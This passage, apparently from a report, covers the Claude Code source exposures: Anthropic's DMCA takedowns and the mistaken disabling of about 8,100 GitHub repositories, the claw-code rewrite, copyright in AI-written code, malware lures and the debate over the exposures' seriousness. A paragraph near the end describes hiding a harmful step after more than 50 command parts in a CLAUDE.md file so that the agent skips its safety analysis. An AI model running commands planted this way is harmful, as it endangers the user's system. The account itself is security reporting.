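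They also found that Codex had copied the exact names of Claude Code's hooks, which are points where users can make the program run their own commands. This is poor evidence that OpenAI drew on the exposed source, because users need to know the names to use hooks.

Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *SDAD*, relied on press coverage instead of the code. They used the exposure as an example of how large an agent product can become, and wrote that Claude Code's architecture centers on background agents such as KAIROS and autoDream. This conflicts with the source-level study by Liu and colleagues, who placed an ordinary request-and-response loop at the center and could not confirm that KAIROS was running. Nguyen and Nguyen were more careful about how much of Claude Code an AI had written, declining to infer a percentage from press reports or user forums because no audited study existed.

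## Anthropic's statements, its copyright notices and what followed

Most of what Anthropic said publicly about the February 2025 exposure is in two copyright notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). This US law lets a copyright owner ask a website to remove infringing material without first going to court. GitHub published both notices under the date 10 March 2025. Anthropic did not explain in either notice how the code had got out.

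### The two notices of March 2025

In one notice, Anthropic (2025) asked GitHub to remove the repository where Daniel Nakov had put the recovered source. Other users had already made hundreds of forks, which are copies made through GitHub. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice*, the site does not automatically disable forks along with the original, so the complainant has to identify each one. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* explains that the site separates any forks the complainant leaves out from the rest, to avoid disabling them needlessly.

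GitHub makes an exception for networks of more than 100 repositories, which are hard to review in full. It may disable the whole network if the complainant declares, after reviewing a representative number of forks, that all or most forks infringe as much as the original. Anthropic listed about 190 forks and made this declaration. GitHub cited the declaration and the network's size as its reasons for taking down all 438 repositories.

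The other notice (Anthropic, 2025) was against OpenAGI (the modified version without the login requirement) and 11 of its forks. That network was far too small for the same exception. GitHub instead applied its rule for repositories that people are still forking, which lets it also disable any forks that appear before it acts if the complainant has named every known fork. It took down 15 repositories, so three forks had probably appeared after Anthropic made its list.

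In both notices, Anthropic's representative swore under penalty of perjury that the information was accurate and that they could act for the copyright owner. The representative also said they believed in good faith that the copying was unauthorized, and that they had considered fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission. GitHub checks little beyond whether a notice meets the legal minimum, so the takedowns don't show that Anthropic's claims were correct.

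Anthropic also had to identify the original work. It linked to its official Claude Code repository on GitHub, a strange choice because the program's source was private. In the OpenAGI notice it added that this repository, "when first created, contained additional files beyond what is now shown", but it did not name the files. This could mean that Anthropic had briefly published the source on GitHub too, but no other account of the 2025 exposure mentions this, and OpenAGI's developer wrote that the code came from the official package. Anthropic may just have been explaining why the linked page did not match the copied files.

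### The 2026 statement and an excessive takedown

After the second exposure, Anthropic said in a short press statement quoted by Axios that a release had included "some internal source code" because of "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". It added that no sensitive customer data or credentials had been exposed and that it was introducing measures to prevent a repeat. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Boris Cherny's team had already made a couple of fixes and was adding automation and more checks. The press digest pete-builds (2026) reported that Paul Smith, Anthropic's commercial chief, attributed the exposure to "process errors" connected with the company's rapid releases.

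The statement is accurate if "breach" means a break-in. Anthropic ruled out harm to customers' data but did not deny losing confidential information of its own, such as its product plans.

Late on 31 March, GitHub received a notice against a repository belonging to the user nirholas and against nearly 100 named forks, according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*. Anthropic again declared that most of the forks infringed to the same extent as the parent, and GitHub again disabled the entire network, this time about 8,100 repositories.

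Developers who had never shared the exposed code soon complained, and PiunikaWeb named three. Theo, who runs t3.gg, had used a fork only to propose an edit to a skill, a file of instructions for Claude. Daniel San's fork contained only skills, examples and documentation. Danila Poyarkov had only forked Anthropic's public repository.

These complaints make sense if nirholas's repository was in the same fork network as Anthropic's official one. If one developer forks the official repository to correct its documentation and another replaces the contents of their fork with the exposed source, GitHub counts both forks as part of one network. Disabling that network would also disable the first developer's legitimate fork. The 2025 notice seems not to have caused this problem, probably because Nakov had started a new repository, so every fork in its network began as a copy of the recovered code.

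Anthropic then asked GitHub to limit the takedown to the repositories it had listed. APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* describes this as a partial retraction that left the takedown in place for one repository and 96 forks. Those 97 were just over 1 percent of the repositories GitHub had disabled.

| Repository named in the notice | Forks listed | Repositories disabled |
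|---|---|---|
| Nakov's copy, 2025 | About 190 | 438 |
| OpenAGI, 2025 | 11 | 15 |
| nirholas's copy, 2026 | 96 | About 8,100, later reduced to 97 |

Cherny wrote that the wider takedown was "not intentional" and that Anthropic was working with GitHub to fix it. The newsletter writer Gergely Orosz called it DMCA abuse and said that filing a notice against something that infringes no copyright is illegal. But according to GitHub's guide, the law provides for damages against someone who "knowingly" makes a material misrepresentation, so an honest mistake may not qualify. The declaration about the forks was still wrong. Anthropic had probably checked forks of nirholas's repository without looking at the rest of the network. GitHub shares the responsibility because, under its rules, it only "may consider" disabling a large network.

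Some later accounts, including Jenkins (2026), *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, and heise online's *Claude Code Leak*, describe this as 8,100 separate notices. That is the number of repositories GitHub disabled, mostly on the basis of one declaration. OODA Loop's *Anthropic Races to Contain Leak of Code Behind Claude AI Agent* reports that more than 8,000 "copies and adaptations" were removed, which is also too high because many of the repositories contained no exposed code. For comparison, Jenkins cites GitHub's figures for all of 2025, when 2,661 notices affected 47,288 repositories, or about 18 per notice.

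### Surviving copies and claw-code

The takedown made complete copies harder to find on GitHub but did not eliminate them. wshoffner wrote in *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It* that people had archived the code on decentralized platforms that do not respond to takedown notices. Barbaste and colleagues were still able to study the code and compare it with the July release of Codex. theinnovationattorney argued in *The Claude Source Code Leak* that the legal tools available to Anthropic were designed for use against a single wrongdoer and were unsuited to code that spreads worldwide almost at once.

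wshoffner also put the number of forks at more than 41,500, about five times the size of the network that GitHub disabled. The larger number may include forks of other uploads or of rewritten versions, but wshoffner does not break it down.

The best-known rewrite is claw-code. According to Jenkins, the Korean developer Sigrid Jin used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the core of Claude Code in Python overnight. Slashdot's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* (2026) carried a report that the programmer behind a rewrite wanted to keep the information available without risking a takedown. Evren, who writes a newsletter on law for AI products, reported that claw-code gained 100,000 stars on GitHub in one day, while pete-builds gives 145,000. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest rather than use.

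PiunikaWeb called the rewrite OpenCode, but that is the older project that had already clashed with Anthropic over Claude logins.

Claw-code's developers say that it contains no proprietary Anthropic source code and that independent audits confirm this. They acknowledge that the exposure is part of the project's background and describe the repository as "now" centered on Python instead of the exposed TypeScript, which suggests that an earlier version included the TypeScript.

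The rewrite could still infringe even if it contains none of Anthropic's files. A translator, for example, needs permission even though the translated novel may not share a sentence with the original. But copyright protects how a programmer expresses something in code, not what the code does, so anyone may write a new coding agent that works in a similar way.

Software companies have traditionally handled this problem with a "clean room". One team studies the original program and describes what it does, then a second team, which has never seen the code, writes a new program from the description. Jenkins doubted that claw-code was written this way and thought it was probably a derivative work, meaning one based on an existing work closely enough to need the owner's permission. Fair use might still protect it. In *Google v. Oracle*, the US Supreme Court allowed Google to reuse parts of a programming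 interface so that programmers could apply their existing skills on a new platform. But claw-code could compete with Claude Code for subscribers, which counts against fair use.

A court would need to compare the two programs, and no case appears to have begun. Claw-code was still online when Jenkins wrote on 30 April.

### Copyright in code written by Claude

Anthropic's claim also depends on whether it has a copyright in the code. US copyright protects only works with a human author, and Claude reportedly wrote much of Claude Code. Jenkins and heise online repeat an estimate of about 90 percent. Evren cites a statement by Anthropic's lead engineer that Claude had written all of the engineer's recent contributions, but this is little evidence about older code or other programmers' work.

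In the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic later told investors more generally that its models "write a large and growing share of our code" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The statement did not give a percentage for Claude Code.

The main precedent is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which a federal appeals court refused copyright for an image because Stephen Thaler had named an AI system as its only author. In March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Evren pointed out that this left the ruling in place without endorsing it, and that no court had yet applied the rule to code from an AI coding tool. Thaler had claimed no human contribution, whereas Anthropic's programmers presumably gave Claude instructions, rejected some of its work and decided how the parts should fit together.

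It is unclear how much of this counts as authorship. Evren thought that code would probably qualify if a programmer had substantially redirected it, but probably not if the programmer had accepted it word for word. For the graphic novel *Zarya of the Dawn*, the US Copyright Office registered the human-written text but not the AI-generated images. In a pending case, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, an artist is seeking copyright in an image made with more than 600 prompts and later edited by hand.

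If courts treat software in the same way, Anthropic's case is strongest against complete copies, because these include whatever its employees wrote themselves. A case against claw-code would be harder, because Anthropic would have to show that Jin's version copied protected expression from the human-written parts, and not just ideas or unprotected code.

A developer could have tested some of this by filing a counter notice. GitHub's policy is then to restore the material within 10 to 14 days unless the complainant goes to court. But no lawsuit over either exposure seems to have been reported, so Anthropic's ownership remains untested. Copyright may not be its only possible claim. *When Proprietary Code Escapes* (2026), from the law firm Venable, also treats the exposure as a trade secret risk.

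### Malware and an unrelated attack

Within a day, criminals were using the publicity to spread malware. *Weaponizing Trust Signals*, by the security company Trend Micro, describes fake GitHub repositories that offered the "leaked" source or unlocked features. Anyone who ran the download installed Vidar, which steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and GhostSocks, which lets criminals route internet traffic through the victim's computer.

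Trend Micro found 104 repositories with related keywords created within a week of the exposure, and confirmed that two of them distributed malware. The criminals behind those two had probably been running the operation since February, imitating more than 25 software brands. They did not need any of Anthropic's code, so this harm came from the attention the exposure received.

The same-day attack on the axios library was a separate matter. The attackers tampered with a package that was not Anthropic's, and the period of risk ended about five hours before Chaofan Shou announced the source map, so the attack cannot have been a response to that announcement. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Suffers Two Data Exposures in Five Days* identifies the malicious versions as 1.14.1 and 0.30.4 and reports that anyone who installed them should treat the machine as compromised.

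### The letter from Congress and the later record

On 2 April Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026) published parts of the letter. Gottheimer opened by supporting the company in its dispute with the Pentagon. He called Claude "a critical part of our national security operations" and warned that the United States would lose its advantage if others replicated it. He also asked why Anthropic had relaxed some internal safety rules, and how exposed Claude was to misuse and further attacks.

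The warning about replication is overstated, because nobody could reproduce Claude from the harness alone. Gottheimer's concern about distillation relates more closely to the code, because the source map revealed some of Anthropic's defenses against distillation.

Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply. In May, Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office welcomed a change by the company on a different subject (*Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*, 2026). Anthropic had agreed to let participants in Project Glasswing, its program for finding software vulnerabilities with its Mythos model, share urgent findings with others.

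No detailed post-mortem of the 2026 exposure seems to exist, and Cherny's brief posts remain the fullest account from inside the company. Anthropic's prospectus, which became public on 26 October, contains about 94 pages of risks. Nolan picked out five risks, including that misaligned models could introduce vulnerabilities into Anthropic's own systems. The source code exposures were not among the five, though the filing may cover them elsewhere.

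### The dispute over seriousness

Critics saw a contradiction between the exposures and Anthropic's reputation for caution. Axios observed that a company marketing itself as the safety-first laboratory had published its own source code. Ghaffary and Anderson's *Anthropic accidentally exposes system behind Claude Code* said the incident raised questions about the security of a company that had built its brand on safety. Information Age's *Anthropic blames human error for Claude source code leak* quotes analysts at the research firm Gartner, who grouped the incident with other "reliability and communication failures" and advised customers to demand proof of "operational maturity".

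The best evidence for this view is that Anthropic published another source map after seeing in 2025 that one could expose its code. It also blamed human error for leaving nearly 3,000 internal files public a few days earlier. People make mistakes everywhere, so a company that publishes software often needs automatic checks to catch them. Cherny implicitly accepted this point when he promised more automation.

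Two errors in preparing a public download are good evidence of poor release checks, but only weak evidence about how well Anthropic protects the servers that hold Claude's model weights.

The exposure could be considered minor because anyone could already study much of Claude Code. Axios noted that outside developers had reverse-engineered it before, and concluded that the exposure "won't sink Anthropic". This is a good reason to think that exposing the prompts did little harm, but a weaker one for the unreleased features. Axios also thought that competitors had gained a free education in building a coding agent. The Deep Dive reported that Claude Code was bringing in an estimated $2.5 billion a year by then, so even a modest advantage for a competitor could matter.

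Security experts also disagreed about the danger to users. Roy Paz told Nolan that details of Anthropic's internal systems might help sophisticated attackers get around its safeguards. According to pete-builds, the security company Adversa AI used the exposed code to find that Claude Code skipped its detailed safety analysis when a command contained more than 50 parts, and simply asked the user for approval. Attackers could have found the same weakness and exploited it by hiding a harmful step at the end of a long list in a project's `CLAUDE.md` file. The exposed source already contained a fix, but Anthropic had not switched it on in the public version.

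Other criticism concerned the product more than the exposure. Michael Bell, the head of the security firm Suzu Labs, told CPO Magazine that Claude Code collects device and session data before the user types anything, and that certain settings can extend this to whole conversations. Any problem with this data collection existed before the exposure, which helped outsiders notice it. Bell also found signs that government customers use the same codebase, but did not know whether Anthropic had added protections for them.
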